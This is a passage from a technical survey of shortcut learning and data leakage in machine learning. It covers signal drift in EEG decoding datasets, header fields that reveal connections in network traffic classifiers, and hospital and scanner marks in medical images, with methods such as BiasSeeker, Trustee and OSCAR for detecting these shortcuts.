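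Palazzo and colleagues attribute the much greater drift in the Purdue data to the way the sessions were run. Their own volunteers rested after every ten classes, or just under six minutes. Li and colleagues recorded for over 23 minutes and reported no breaks. Palazzo and colleagues argue that people's attention wanes well before that, and that once volunteers stop taking in the pictures, the recording contains little except drift. In their view, the rapid-event design made this worse, because the brain is still processing one picture when the next appears, and volunteers don't notice the classes when they are mixed. They argue that a fair test would have left randomly timed gaps between the pictures.

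Their other complaint is that Li and colleagues trained a separate model for each person. Drift differs from person to person, so a model trained on everyone together should have to rely on what people share. When Palazzo and colleagues pooled their subjects, EEG-ChannelNet scored 40.5% on the block design and 15.8% on the rapid-event recordings with block labels. The Purdue CNN had averaged 53.4% and 53.3% on the corresponding Purdue recordings. Palazzo and colleagues could get results like Purdue's only by deliberately contaminating their data. They applied the filter across the electrodes instead of across time, which turned the signals into an almost regular pattern. The CNN, trained on each person separately, then scored 66.8% and 47.2%.

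### What the experiments settle

Both sides now agree that drift inflated the original result. The relabelling experiment and the watermelon recordings show that drift alone can produce accuracies as high as the original ones. The reply shows that the size of the effect varies a good deal with how people record and filter the data, so the Purdue figures can't be applied directly to the original dataset.

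The reply's evidence that the data are clean is weaker than it looks. A model trained only on recordings of people watching pictures may fail on a blank screen because the whole signal differs, even if it relies on drift whenever a picture is present. Pooling doesn't remove the shortcut either, because every test recording still has neighbours from the same person and block in the training set. In the deliberately contaminated data, pooling cut the CNN's accuracy on the block design to 8.7%, but raised the accuracy of EEG-ChannelNet, the group's own best model, from 80.3% to 91.6%.

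The argument from fast activity has a similar gap. The Purdue filter also removed everything below 14 cycles per second, and the CNN still recognised arbitrary blocks 47.7% of the time. The strength of fast activity can change slowly, for instance if a person gradually tenses a muscle. Accuracy did rise with session length, from 4.4 percentage points above chance in the shortest sessions to 61.9 in the longest, but these figures come from two laboratories and different kinds of test. Boredom can't explain the watermelon results either, although Xu and colleagues didn't test short sessions with breaks.

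It is still unknown how much of the 48.8% reflects the pictures. Reanalysing the original data cannot answer this, because each person saw each class in only one block. Answering it would require recording several blocks per class in different orders, with short sessions and breaks, and testing the model on blocks left out of training.

Palazzo and colleagues also point out that failing to find a signal in a small experiment doesn't prove that none exists. The first Purdue attempt with randomly ordered pictures had not beaten chance, so Ahmed, Wilbur and colleagues collected 20 times as much data for *Object classification from randomized EEG trials* (2020). They showed one person 1,000 pictures from each of the 40 classes in random order. Accuracy was slightly but significantly above chance. A rapid-event recording therefore does contain some information about the class, but far too little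 to support the earlier claims, at least in this one person.

The two groups have continued to disagree. In *Confounds in the Data*, Ahmed and colleagues reported that EEG-ChannelNet did not remedy the problem. In *Still an Ineffective Method With supertrials/ERPs*, Bharadwaj, Wilbur and Siskind (2023) repeated the comparison of models on a large new dataset without the confound and again reached an unfavourable conclusion about EEG-ChannelNet. Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues published a rebuttal in December 2024.

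### Repeated pictures

Mixing the classes doesn't remove every shortcut. Because EEG is noisy, researchers often show the same picture many times. If some showings are in the training set and others are in the test set, a model can learn to recognise individual pictures. For example, it may identify twelve particular faces without having learned anything that faces have in common.

Kilgallen, Pearlmutter and Siskind (2024), in *Learning Exemplar Representations in Single-Trial EEG Category Decoding*, tested for this with another meaningless-label control. They used a public dataset in which ten people had viewed 72 pictures in random order, seeing each picture 72 times. The pictures came from six categories, such as human faces and fruit, with 12 pictures in each. The researchers built 12 "pseudocategories", each containing one picture from every real category. A pseudocategory has no common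 theme, so a model can beat the chance level of 8.3% only by recognising the pictures themselves. All six models did, with accuracies from 10.7% to 16.7%. In a second dataset, with five pseudocategories of 23 pictures each, the models scored between 22.1% and 30.6%, where chance was 20%.

These effects are small compared with those of drift, but Kilgallen and colleagues counted 12 studies that used the first dataset to decode categories without mentioning the risk. Kilgallen's team didn't rerun any of the published models, so it isn't clear how much of the reported accuracy comes from repeated pictures. The remedy is to put all showings of a picture on the same side of the split.

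Like a partial-input baseline, a control with meaningless labels shows that a shortcut is available, but it doesn't show that a model trained on the real labels uses it.

### Block-design data in 2025 and 2026

Spampinato's dataset is still in use, often under the name EEGCVPR40. *A Survey on Bridging EEG Signals and Generative AI* (2025) and *Brain3D* (2026) both list it among the most widely used benchmarks for generating images from EEG. *Brain3D* also turns the images into three-dimensional models. Image generation is vulnerable to the same problem, since Xu and colleagues found that a model could also use drift to retrieve or generate the "right" picture.

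*EEG2Vision* (2026) keeps the original split into training and test data, so its test recordings share blocks with its training recordings. It compares image generation with 128, 64, 32 and 24 electrodes, but a good result with few electrodes is hard to interpret on this dataset. Li and colleagues had already reached 82% on the same data with 24 electrodes, probably because of drift. *Brain-Gen* (2025) also uses the original split but describes a precaution against leakage. It cuts recordings into overlapping windows separately within the training, validation and test sets, so that no recording contributes to more than one set. This prevents one kind of leakage, but neighbouring recordings from the same block are still on both sides of the split.

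The problem also affects other datasets. Li and colleagues examined 122 papers that classified EEG data and judged that about a third had similar faults, a third did not, and the rest gave too little detail to tell. Palazzo and colleagues object, with some justification, that the survey doesn't say which papers fall into which group. Li and colleagues also found about a dozen papers in which the fault came from reusing data from carefully designed block experiments in ways the original researchers had not foreseen.

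Other recent work does apply controls. *Beyond Alignment* (2026) uses THINGS-EEG, in which ten people saw a rapid stream of pictures. The training set covers 1,654 kinds of object and the test set covers 200 others, so a model can't succeed by matching a test picture to a training block of the same class or by memorizing the picture. However, the paper follows the usual practice of averaging the recordings from the 80 showings of each test picture, which makes the task much easier than decoding the recording from a single showing.

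A model's mistakes on an existing dataset can be an easy way to spot a problem with stimulus order. *Handwriting decoding as a challenging motor task for EEG Foundation Models* (2026) examines a block-design dataset in which people wrote letters. The model tended to confuse neighbours in the alphabet, such as *f* and *g*, as well as letters with similar strokes. If the volunteers wrote the letters in alphabetical order, neighbouring letters were also close in time, and the paper warns that the model may have learned the time of the recording instead of the hand movement.

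## Addresses, counters and timestamps in network traffic data

Network traffic classification means working out which application or website produced a stream of data packets. Network operators use it to manage capacity and find malicious software. They used to rely on a packet's port number, which indicated the type of service, or on its contents. Neither works well now, because applications share or change ports and encryption hides the contents. Researchers have turned to neural networks that read the raw bytes of packets, with reported accuracies of up to 98%. In *The Sweet Danger of Sugar*, Zhao, Dettori and colleagues (2025) re-evaluated several of these networks and found that much of their accuracy came from header fields that reveal which connection a packet belongs to. Slow drift in EEG data causes a similar problem by revealing which block a recording came from.

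### How a header reveals the connection

Every packet starts with headers, which usually stay readable when the contents are encrypted. They contain the addresses of the two computers and a port number for the program at each end. Most of the datasets below consist largely of traffic that uses TCP, a protocol that delivers data reliably and in order. TCP numbers every byte a computer sends. A packet's sequence number is the position of its first byte, and its acknowledgement number is the position of the next byte the sender expects to receive. The headers can also include a timestamp from the sender's clock. The packets that two programs exchange over one connection form a *flow*.

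Researchers typically build a labelled dataset by running one application at a time, recording its traffic, and labelling every packet with the application's name. A model can then infer the label from the test computer's address, or from the sequence and acknowledgement numbers that count the data exchanged. According to Zhao and colleagues, the two computers choose random starting numbers when they connect, and the numbers in later packets stay close to them. Two packets with sequence numbers of 3,912,004,100 and 3,912,005,548 therefore almost certainly belong to the same flow. Together, the sequence and acknowledgement numbers act as a hidden flow identifier of about 64 bits. Timestamps also link packets from the same session.

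A hidden identifier is most useful to a model when developers split the data at random by packet, which puts packets from the same flow in both the training set and the test set. Zhao and colleagues demonstrated this with ET-BERT, a network modelled on the language model BERT. Its task was to recognise which of 120 websites a packet came from:

| Split between training and test data | Counters and timestamps | Accuracy |
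|---|---|---|
| By packet | Unchanged | 97.4% |
| By packet | Randomised in the test data only | 19.5% |
| By packet | Removed from both | 52.2% |
| By flow | Unchanged | 28.0% |

The drop to 19.5% shows that the trained model depended on these fields. It doesn't show how well a model could do without them, because random numbers in the fields can cause extra errors in a model that has learned to rely on them. Retraining without the fields gave 52.2%, still well above the 28.0% for a split by flow, so packets from the same flow probably share other traces too. The comparison is imperfect because, for the split by flow, the team also balanced the training set by discarding examples from the larger classes, which may have lowered accuracy.

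ET-BERT was pre-trained on unlabelled traffic, which was meant to teach it general patterns. When the team replaced the pre-trained weights with random ones, accuracy in the first test hardly changed (97.1%). The shortcut was so easy to learn that the test couldn't show whether pre-training had taught the model anything useful.

Splitting by flow doesn't stop a model from using addresses. On the website task with this split, a random forest, which combines many decision trees, had a macro F1 score of 78.0 out of 100 with addresses and 39.4 without them. Macro F1 balances missed cases against false alarms and counts every website equally. A server's address is good evidence of which website someone is visiting, at least until the site moves to another server. Zhao and colleagues let the designer choose between hiding such fields to make the model more general and keeping them to build a model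 for a particular network.

### Scoring each field by its link with the label

Developers who remove suspicious fields usually work from a fixed list. BiasSeeker, which Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Bias in the Shadows*, instead searches each dataset for the fields that best predict its labels. It does this without training a classifier, in five steps:

1. A packet-reading program, tshark, extracts every field from every packet.
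2. BiasSeeker converts the fields to numbers, groups some numerical fields into bins, and drops constant or trivial ones such as the packet's position in the file.
3. It scores how strongly each field is associated with the label.
4. It ranks the fields and keeps the highest as candidates.
5. A person sorts the candidates into three types, and each type then undergoes its own tests.

The score is based on *mutual information*, a measure of how much knowing the field *X* reduces uncertainty about the label *Y*:

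I(*X*; *Y*) = Σ P(*x*, *y*) log [P(*x*, *y*) / (P(*x*) P(*y*))].

The sum runs over every combination of a field value *x* and a label *y*. If the field and the label are independent, each fraction is 1 and the mutual information is zero. With base-2 logarithms, mutual information is measured in bits, and a field that fully determines which of two equally common labels applies has one bit of mutual information with the label.

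Mutual information favours fields with many values. If every packet has a different number, the number identifies the packet and therefore its label, although it is useless for a new packet. *Adjusted mutual information* (AMI) corrects for this:

AMI(*X*, *Y*) = (I(*X*; *Y*) − E[I]) / (max{H(*X*), H(*Y*)} − E[I]).

Here H is entropy, the uncertainty in a variable before anything else is known. E[I] is the mutual information expected by chance, averaged over all ways of shuffling the labels among the packets (a permutation null). AMI is 1 if field values and labels match one to one, and about 0 if they match no better than chance.

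Suppose a dataset has four packets from a chat application and four from a video application. One port appears in three chat packets and one video packet, and another port appears in the rest. The port has 0.189 bits of information about the label. There are 70 ways to distribute the labels. In 2 of them, ports and labels match perfectly (1 bit), in 32 they split three to one as here (0.189 bits), and in 36 they are unrelated (0 bits). The average is 0.115 bits. Ports and labels each have an entropy of 1 bit, so the AMI is (0.189 − 0.115) / (1 − 0.115), or 0.08. The same calculation for other fields gives:

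| Field in the eight packets | Mutual information | Expected by chance | AMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Port, three-to-one match | 0.189 | 0.115 | 0.08 |
| Port, perfect match | 1 | 0.115 | 1 |
| Flow number (four flows of two packets) | 1 | 0.429 | 0.36 |
| Packet number (all different) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The correction works as intended for the packet number. But the flow number scores only 0.36 even though it determines every label in this dataset, because its entropy of 2 bits enlarges the denominator. Raw sequence numbers are more like the packet number, since almost every packet has a different one. Sequence numbers from the same flow are close together, which makes the flow identifiable, but AMI captures this only when the numbers fall into the same bin. The score of a counter therefore depends heavily on the choice of bins.

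AMI can also be too high, because BiasSeeker scores packets individually and the null shuffles them as if they were independent. Suppose each of two applications has two flows of 1,000 packets, and some setting happens to be on in two of the four flows. One time in three, the setting will match the applications perfectly by chance, giving an AMI of 1. It then predicts the label in the dataset, but the score is no evidence that it will do so in new flows.

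### Three types of field

Wang and colleagues applied BiasSeeker to 19 public datasets covering three tasks: recognising applications or activities behind a virtual private network (VPN), which sends traffic through an encrypted tunnel; recognising malware; and recognising applications or websites that use ordinary encryption. Addresses and ports consistently ranked near the top in all three. Hardware addresses and window sizes were also prominent in the malware data, and sequence numbers and timestamps were prominent in the data on ordinary encrypted applications.

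The paper calls addresses and ports *data-leakage identifiers* because researchers often use them to label the data. The server name indication (SNI), the website name that a browser sends in readable form when it connects, is another such identifier.

Sequence numbers, acknowledgement numbers and timestamps are *relative artifacts*. Their absolute values depend on the connection, but the differences between them are meaningful. For example, subtracting sequence number 3,912,004,100 from 3,912,005,548 gives 1,448, the number of bytes sent in between, and the difference between two timestamps reflects the time between packets. Relative encoding keeps these differences and discards the starting value. BiasSeeker computes the AMI for both absolute and relative encodings, and a large drop from the first to the second suggests that the absolute value identifies the session or the computer. The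 drop was largest in the malware data, especially for timestamps, and smallest in the VPN data.

The remaining type, *task-agnostic fields*, includes checksums, the window size and the time to live (TTL). The window size states how much data a computer is ready to receive, and the TTL is a counter that each router on the way reduces by one. To test whether such a field depends on the network, the paper uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

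KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*v*) log [*P*(*v*) / *Q*(*v*)],

where *P*(*v*) and *Q*(*v*) are the frequencies of the value *v* in two networks. BiasSeeker computes it for each application separately and takes the average. It is zero if the frequencies are identical. Wang and colleagues compared a stable connection of 100 megabits per second with a 10-megabit one that had delays of about 200 milliseconds and lost 2.5% to 5% of its packets. The divergence was 2.36 for the window size, 0.53 for TCP's control flags, and only 0.06 for the length of the TCP data.

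This is good evidence that the window size depends on the connection, but not that it is a shortcut. If every application used the same connection, a model couldn't use the connection to identify the application. Setting the window size to zero in the CrossNet2021 dataset reduced the accuracy of NetMamba, a pre-trained neural network, only from 0.947 to 0.928. A model that relies on window size could still fail on a slower network, but establishing that would require a test across the two networks.

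### Where the scores and the models disagree

Wang and colleagues ran occlusion tests on six of the datasets, with NetMamba and a decision tree, which classifies a flow through a series of yes-or-no questions. Both models received the first five packets of each flow, and the data were split by flow. These are the accuracies on two VPN datasets:

| Dataset | Change to the headers | NetMamba | Decision tree |
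|---|---|---|---|
| ISCXVPN2016 | None | 0.885 | 0.913 |
| ISCXVPN2016 | Random addresses and ports | 0.782 | 0.834 |
| ISCXVPN2016 | Sequence and acknowledgement numbers set to zero | 0.884 | 0.910 |
| SurfsharkVPN | None | 0.962 | 0.966 |
| SurfsharkVPN | Random addresses and ports | 0.916 | 0.944 |
| SurfsharkVPN | Sequence and acknowledgement numbers set to zero | 0.857 | 0.952 |
| SurfsharkVPN | Random starting numbers, differences kept | 0.853 | 0.955 |

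Both models lose accuracy on ISCXVPN2016 without addresses and ports, which fits the ranking. But the SurfsharkVPN results contradict one of the paper's conclusions. Wang and colleagues infer that sequence numbers are not strong shortcuts in the VPN data because absolute and relative sequence numbers had similar AMI. Yet on SurfsharkVPN, NetMamba lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy without these fields, over twice as much as without addresses and ports. Each SurfsharkVPN test set had only about 150 flows, but the drop corresponds to about 16 of them and is similar in both occlusion tests. The decision tree's loss corresponds to about two flows and could be noise.

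NetMamba's accuracy also fell when the sequence numbers changed but the differences between them stayed the same, so it was probably using the absolute values. A random starting number couldn't help it classify a new flow, but Wang and colleagues note that the starting value typically depends on when the connection began. If so, it would be a timing artefact that reveals when each application was recorded. The altered numbers may instead have disrupted what NetMamba had learned in pre-training. The paper doesn't test either explanation. In both cases, a similar AMI for two encodings doesn't show that a model would use them in the same way.

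Removing the addresses and ports consistently reduced accuracy on all six datasets. The paper claims the same for the SNI, but when the team set the SNI to zero on SurfsharkVPN, NetMamba's accuracy rose from 0.962 to 0.978.

A network can rely heavily on a shortcut even when it could perform almost as well without it. In *Beyond Measurement Metrics*, Cherepanov, Sessler and colleagues (2026) trained a convolutional network to recognise applications in the ISCX data, with the addresses hidden. Its accuracy fell from 93.6% to 50.2% when they also hid ports, sequence numbers and acknowledgement numbers in the test data. After retraining without these fields, it reached 91.1%. As a partial-input baseline, they trained another model on only the two port numbers and the sequence number, and it scored 93.3%. The first network therefore relied on a shortcut that was sufficient by itself, but other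 information in the packets was almost as useful. That information may reflect how the applications behave or may be another shortcut.

Cherepanov and colleagues also found that, on average, 87% of an application's combinations of source port, destination port and protocol occurred in no other application. This is less serious than it sounds, because computers usually pick one of the ports from a range of thousands for each connection, so many combinations would be unique to one application even if the choice had nothing to do with the application. AMI is meant to discount this kind of chance agreement. A combination that occurs in a single flow can help a model only if packets from that flow are in both the training set and the test set.

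### Fields that predict only in combination

Wang and colleagues justify ranking fields one at a time by arguing that a model can exploit a field as a shortcut only if the field has non-zero mutual information with the label. They conclude that shortcuts should appear near the top of the ranking, but the argument fails when a model combines fields.

Suppose a team records a chat application and a video application on two laptops over two weeks. To be fair to both applications, it swaps the laptops after the first week:

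| Week | Laptop 1 | Laptop 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chat | Video |
| 2 | Video | Chat |

The laptops have different operating systems, so the TTL identifies the laptop, and the timestamp identifies the week. If each cell supplies the same number of packets, half the packets from each laptop are chat and half are video, and the same is true for each week. TTL and week therefore each have zero mutual information with the label, so neither would rank as a candidate. Together they have one bit of mutual information with it, enough to classify every packet correctly. The label follows the same XOR rule as in LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof, except that here the XOR is the shortcut rather than the real signal.

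Conditional mutual information would find this shortcut, because once the laptop is known, the week gives a full bit of information about the label. But a dataset with 200 fields has 19,900 pairs and more than 1.3 million triples to check, and combined fields have so many values that chance agreement becomes a bigger problem. NetMamba could also combine fields from different packets, which a score for single packets doesn't cover. A shortcut made of two weak cues can still rank low, although perfectly balanced cases like this one should be rare and networks tend to learn single strong cues first. The z-statistic used to find give-away words in text datasets has the same limitation when it tests one word at a time.

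### Explaining the trained model

Trustee, which Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022) presented in *AI/ML for Network Security*, starts from a trained model instead of the dataset and searches for a small decision tree that makes the same predictions. In each round, it trains a tree on a sample of the model's predictions, finds the examples where the tree's predictions differ from the model's, and adds them to the data for later rounds. It picks the tree that best matches the model and cuts it down to the branches that handle the most examples. It repeats the whole process several times and keeps the tree whose predictions best match those of the other trees.

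Jacobs and colleagues used a decision tree to approximate a network that distinguished VPN traffic from other traffic in the ISCX data almost perfectly. A tree with three yes-or-no checks, each on a single byte, matched every decision the network made on the test data. This was possible because the file formats differed. The ordinary traffic included Ethernet headers, while about 90% of the VPN traffic did not, so the same byte position held different fields. Byte 49, for example, was usually the protocol number in VPN traffic but part of a hardware address in ordinary traffic.

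When the team altered those three bytes in the VPN examples to look like ordinary traffic, the network's F1 score stayed at 0.955. It fell to 0.856 when they altered bytes 32 to 63, and to 0.398 when they altered the first 128 of the 784 bytes. The headers contained many copies of the same clue, and the tree used only one set of them. A tree can therefore match a model's answers without using the same features, so an occlusion test is still necessary.

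Trustee can still reveal a shortcut that would be hard to guess. In CIC-IDS-2017, a dataset of simulated attacks, the harmless traffic came from inside the test network and the attacks came from outside. Most attacks came from a Linux computer with an initial TTL of 64, while one kind came from a Windows computer with an initial TTL of 128. Trustee's decision tree for a model that read individual header bits used the TTL in its top splits.

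### Deciding whether a field is a shortcut

BiasSeeker reduces hundreds of fields to a short list, and Trustee reduces a model to a few rules, but a person must still judge whether a field will be reliable where the model is meant to work. Wang and colleagues say that the SNI may be a valid clue to an application but is unreliable for detecting malware, because the malware's operators can change it. They also accept that addresses can be useful in a controlled industrial network where the layout doesn't change.

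New recordings can test that judgement, and Jacobs and colleagues made some for Heartbleed, an attack that makes a faulty server send back part of its memory. In CIC-IDS-2017, the attacker never closed the connection between requests, which made the recorded intervals unusually long. The team produced 1,000 new attacks with the same tool but closed the connection after each successful reply. A random forest that had detected every Heartbleed attack in the original test data missed all 1,000. The tree that Trustee had extracted from the forest identified Heartbleed by the size of the server's largest reply. That size had barely changed in the new attacks, so the tree again described the model incompletely.

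*In Search of netUnicorn* (2023) describes repeated rounds of data collection and diagnosis with Trustee. The first decision trees separated harmless traffic from attacks by TTL. The researchers traced this to the flat layout of the university network, which gave nearly all the computers producing harmless traffic the same TTL. In the second round, the models relied on the initial window size instead. The trees from the third round were the first to contain no obvious shortcut.

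## Hospital and scanner marks in medical images

Medical images carry traces of the hospital and equipment that produced them. Radiographers put metal tokens in the corner of an X-ray to mark left and right, manufacturers process images differently, and hospital archives may compress them. A trace may be a small group of pixels or a slight change in all of them, so a detection method has to find it before a developer can score or delete it, unlike a trace in network traffic, which sits in a named header field at a fixed position.

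### A pneumonia model at three hospitals

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained convolutional networks on chest X-rays and tested them on images from other hospitals. They used 158,323 images from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Of the Mount Sinai images, 34.2% were labelled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of NIH's and 1.0% of Indiana's. One likely reason is that most Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners, which staff use for patients too unstable to go to the radiology department. Another is that the software labelling the Mount Sinai images counted a case as positive even if the radiologist's report only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

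These are the AUROCs on held-out images:

| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai together | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Within each hospital, the model trained on both did about as well as the model trained on that hospital alone. The large gain in combined AUROC, to 0.931 in the bottom row, came from comparisons between hospitals. Going by the overall pneumonia rates, about 73% of the sick and healthy pairs behind that figure match a sick patient from Mount Sinai with a healthy one from NIH. A rule that ignores the image and ranks everyone from Mount Sinai above everyone from NIH scores 0.861. This is a real case of the two-hospital example from the first section.

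In Indiana, the score of the model trained on both hospitals fell to 0.815 (95% confidence interval 0.745 to 0.885, based on only 39 cases). That was still higher than either single-hospital model scored there, so the extra data may also have helped it learn real signs of pneumonia. The drop shows that the internal score was a poor guide to performance elsewhere, but it isn't evidence that training on both hospitals made the model worse.

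The three hospitals differ in many ways, so Zech and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they changed only the link between hospital and disease. They assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each of the two larger hospitals, and always with 5% pneumonia overall:

| Pneumonia at NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | AUROC, both hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
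| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the model did on the two hospitals it was trained on and the worse it did in Indiana. The individual Indiana scores are imprecise, but the pattern is the same whichever hospital had the sicker patients. This is the study's best evidence that the models used the hospital as a shortcut.

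### Predicting the hospital from the image

A simple way to test whether images reveal their origin is to train a network to predict the hospital. Zech and colleagues did this, and their network correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH images, 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of the Indiana images. The metal tokens helped but weren't necessary. When the team divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Cropping the corners would therefore leave many other regions that identify the hospital.

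Data from a single hospital can have the same problem. Another network correctly identified whether each of the 6,254 portable scans in a Mount Sinai test set came from the inpatient wards or the emergency department. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so a network could also use the department as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia. The two departments had scanners from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency department's images with inverted colours, so that air appeared white. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images later.

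Site prediction can reveal a difference that nobody had suspected, if the dataset records the site. But it shows only that the information is available. Researchers need an experiment like the one with the five sets of patients to find out whether a pneumonia model uses it.

*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) tests datasets with "shortcut detectives", models trained to separate COVID-19 scans from other scans by one property, such as sharpness. If a detective's AUROC differs significantly from 0.5, that property can serve as a shortcut. This method found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals, though those could still contain shortcuts based on properties that weren't tested.

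### COVID-19 detectors and outside hospitals

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many research groups trained detectors on positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another, so every systematic difference between the sources matched the label perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee recreated this set-up with 408 positive images, mostly from figures in scientific papers and from websites, and 112,120 negative images from NIH. They also built a second dataset that should have been safer. Its positive and negative images came from the same region of Spain, although the negative ones all came from one hospital and a different period.

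A network trained on the first dataset lost half its predictive performance on the second. Networks trained on the second dataset also did well on held-out images from it and poorly on the first dataset. DeGrave and colleagues considered two other explanations. Simpler models had the same problem, which suggests that it didn't arise because complex networks are unusually prone to learning such cues. The two datasets might also define a positive case differently, since a patient can test positive for the virus and still have a normal X-ray, but the gap remained when the team counted only cases in which a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19.

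The team looked for shortcuts using heatmaps, which highlight the pixels that most influence a model's answer. The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they frequently highlighted the left and right markers, and they also picked out the image edges and the diaphragm. The team then swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image, a version of the occlusion test. The swap gave the negative image a marker typical of positive ones, and the network's odds of COVID-19 for that image rose about a millionfold. The odds for the positive image fell by a factor of about 280. Out of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, only four raised the negative image's odds more, and none lowered the positive image's odds as much. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they usually were in positive images, also raised the odds sharply. These tests used only a few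 images, so they show that the network can depend on such cues but not how often it does.

The team also trained a generative network to make negative images look positive and positive images look negative. The network changed the markers and image borders, as well as the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease. The datasets therefore contained both shortcuts and a real signal that a network could learn.

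Testing a model on data from an outside hospital can miss a shortcut that also works there. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had passed from front to back or back to front, in both datasets. If either is linked to COVID-19 in both datasets, a model can use it and still pass the external test. The team concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from signs of the disease. That is plausible, but they didn't measure how much of the performance on outside data came from shared shortcuts.

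Testing at more hospitals might not expose a shortcut if they all treat patients the same way. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a chest tube, so many images labelled "collapsed lung" also show a tube. A model that detects the tubes could do well at any hospital with the same practice, then fail in an emergency department where nobody has treated the patients yet. To expose this shortcut, a test set has to contain untreated patients.

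### Grouping heatmaps

*Spectral relevance analysis* (SpRAy), a method from 2019, groups heatmaps so that nobody has to examine 100,000 of them one at a time. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) explain in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* that it shrinks each heatmap to a low resolution and then clusters the results. A person inspects the recurring patterns and decides whether any of them points to a shortcut. For example, if a model recognises some images by a hospital's logo in the bottom left corner, their heatmaps should form a cluster that is bright in that corner.

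This approach needs no shortcut labels and can reveal cues nobody had thought of. It works best for marks that always appear in the same place. A scanner's typical contrast affects the whole image, so it wouldn't necessarily produce a distinctive bright spot. Even a clear cluster shows only where the influential pixels are, not what the model detects there. If the diaphragm is bright, for instance, the model could be responding to disease or to the way the patient was standing.

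Heatmaps can therefore mislead people who rely on them alone. *Efficient Unsupervised Shortcut Learning Detection and Mitigation in Transformers* (Kuhn, Sadiya and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which most detection methods gave users too little information to identify a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues dealt with this by editing the images, which was possible only because they could see the markers.

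### Shortcuts that people can't see

Neural networks can recognise a patient's race from several kinds of medical image in which human experts can't see it. They can also tell sex and race from brain scans, which clinicians generally can't do reliably. If such an attribute correlates with the label in the training data, a model can use it as a shortcut that no one would spot in a heatmap.

OSCAR, which Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, compares heatmaps statistically instead of asking people to interpret them. It uses three models. The first is the model under examination, say one that detects fluid around the lungs. The second predicts the suspected attribute, such as sex, from the same kind of image. The third is a reference model for the original task, trained on data in which the attribute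 and the label are roughly unrelated. The method then has four steps:

1. Divide every image into the same regions, such as the squares of a grid.
2. Produce a heatmap for each model and image, and rank the regions from most to least important.
3. Take each region's median rank over all test images, which gives one ranking per model.
4. Calculate how closely the examined model's ranking agrees with the sex model's, after removing what the reference model's ranking explains.

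The last step is necessary because all three models may favour the centre of the image simply because the body is there. OSCAR uses a *partial correlation*. If *r* is the ordinary correlation between two rankings, and T, S and B stand for the examined model, the sex model and the balanced reference model, the partial correlation is

ρ = (*r*<sub>TS</sub> − *r*<sub>TB</sub> *r*<sub>SB</sub>) / √((1 − *r*<sub>TB</sub>²)(1 − *r*<sub>SB</sub>²)).

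Suppose the examined model's ranking has a correlation of 0.6 with the sex model's, and the sex model's ranking has a correlation of 0.8 with the reference model's. If the correlation between the examined model and the reference model is 0.7, the partial correlation between the examined model and the sex model is only 0.09, so the reference model accounts for nearly all their agreement. If it is 0.3, the partial correlation is 0.63, which suggests that the examined model uses the same regions as the sex model for some other reason.

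Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on models they had deliberately trained on biased data. One training set of chest X-rays contained 4,975 women with fluid around the lungs, 4,975 men without it, and 25 exceptions of each kind. The partial correlation ranged from 0.76 to 0.92, depending on the network and the choice of regions, and fell towards zero as the team increased the exceptions to 40% of the data. The partial correlation was 0.89 for a model that detected Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where the training data had a similar link to sex.

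The study also shows that finding information about an attribute in a model isn't enough to establish how much the model relies on it. The team predicted patients' sex from the internal features of the chest X-ray models. With one type of network, the AUROC was 0.92 for the biased model and 0.91 for the balanced one, although the biased model did much worse on the groups that were rare in its training data. Both models encoded sex, but the partial correlation and the group accuracies indicate that the biased one relied on it far more. Similarly, successful site prediction doesn't by itself show that a model relies on site.

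OSCAR requires the value of the suspected attribute for each training image, so it can only test for shortcuts that someone already suspects. It may also miss a shortcut that the reference model shares, because the calculation removes whatever the two models have in common. The significance test shuffles the heatmap regions as if they were independent, but neighbouring regions usually resemble each other, especially with the default heatmap method, which enlarges a coarse map. The test probably overstates significance as a result, much as BiasSeeker's null model does when it shuffles packets from the same flow.

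The region scores can help correct for a shortcut, but mainly when it has a fixed location. The team reduced the influence of the suspect regions during prediction. In an experiment on recognising blond hair in photographs of faces, with gender as the shortcut, accuracy in the worst-performing group rose from 21% to 75% for one network and from 17% to 38% for another. On the chest X-rays, where the cues for sex seem to be spread over much of the image, worst-group accuracy rose from 26% to 30% for the first network and fell slightly for the second.

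### Several shortcuts in one dataset

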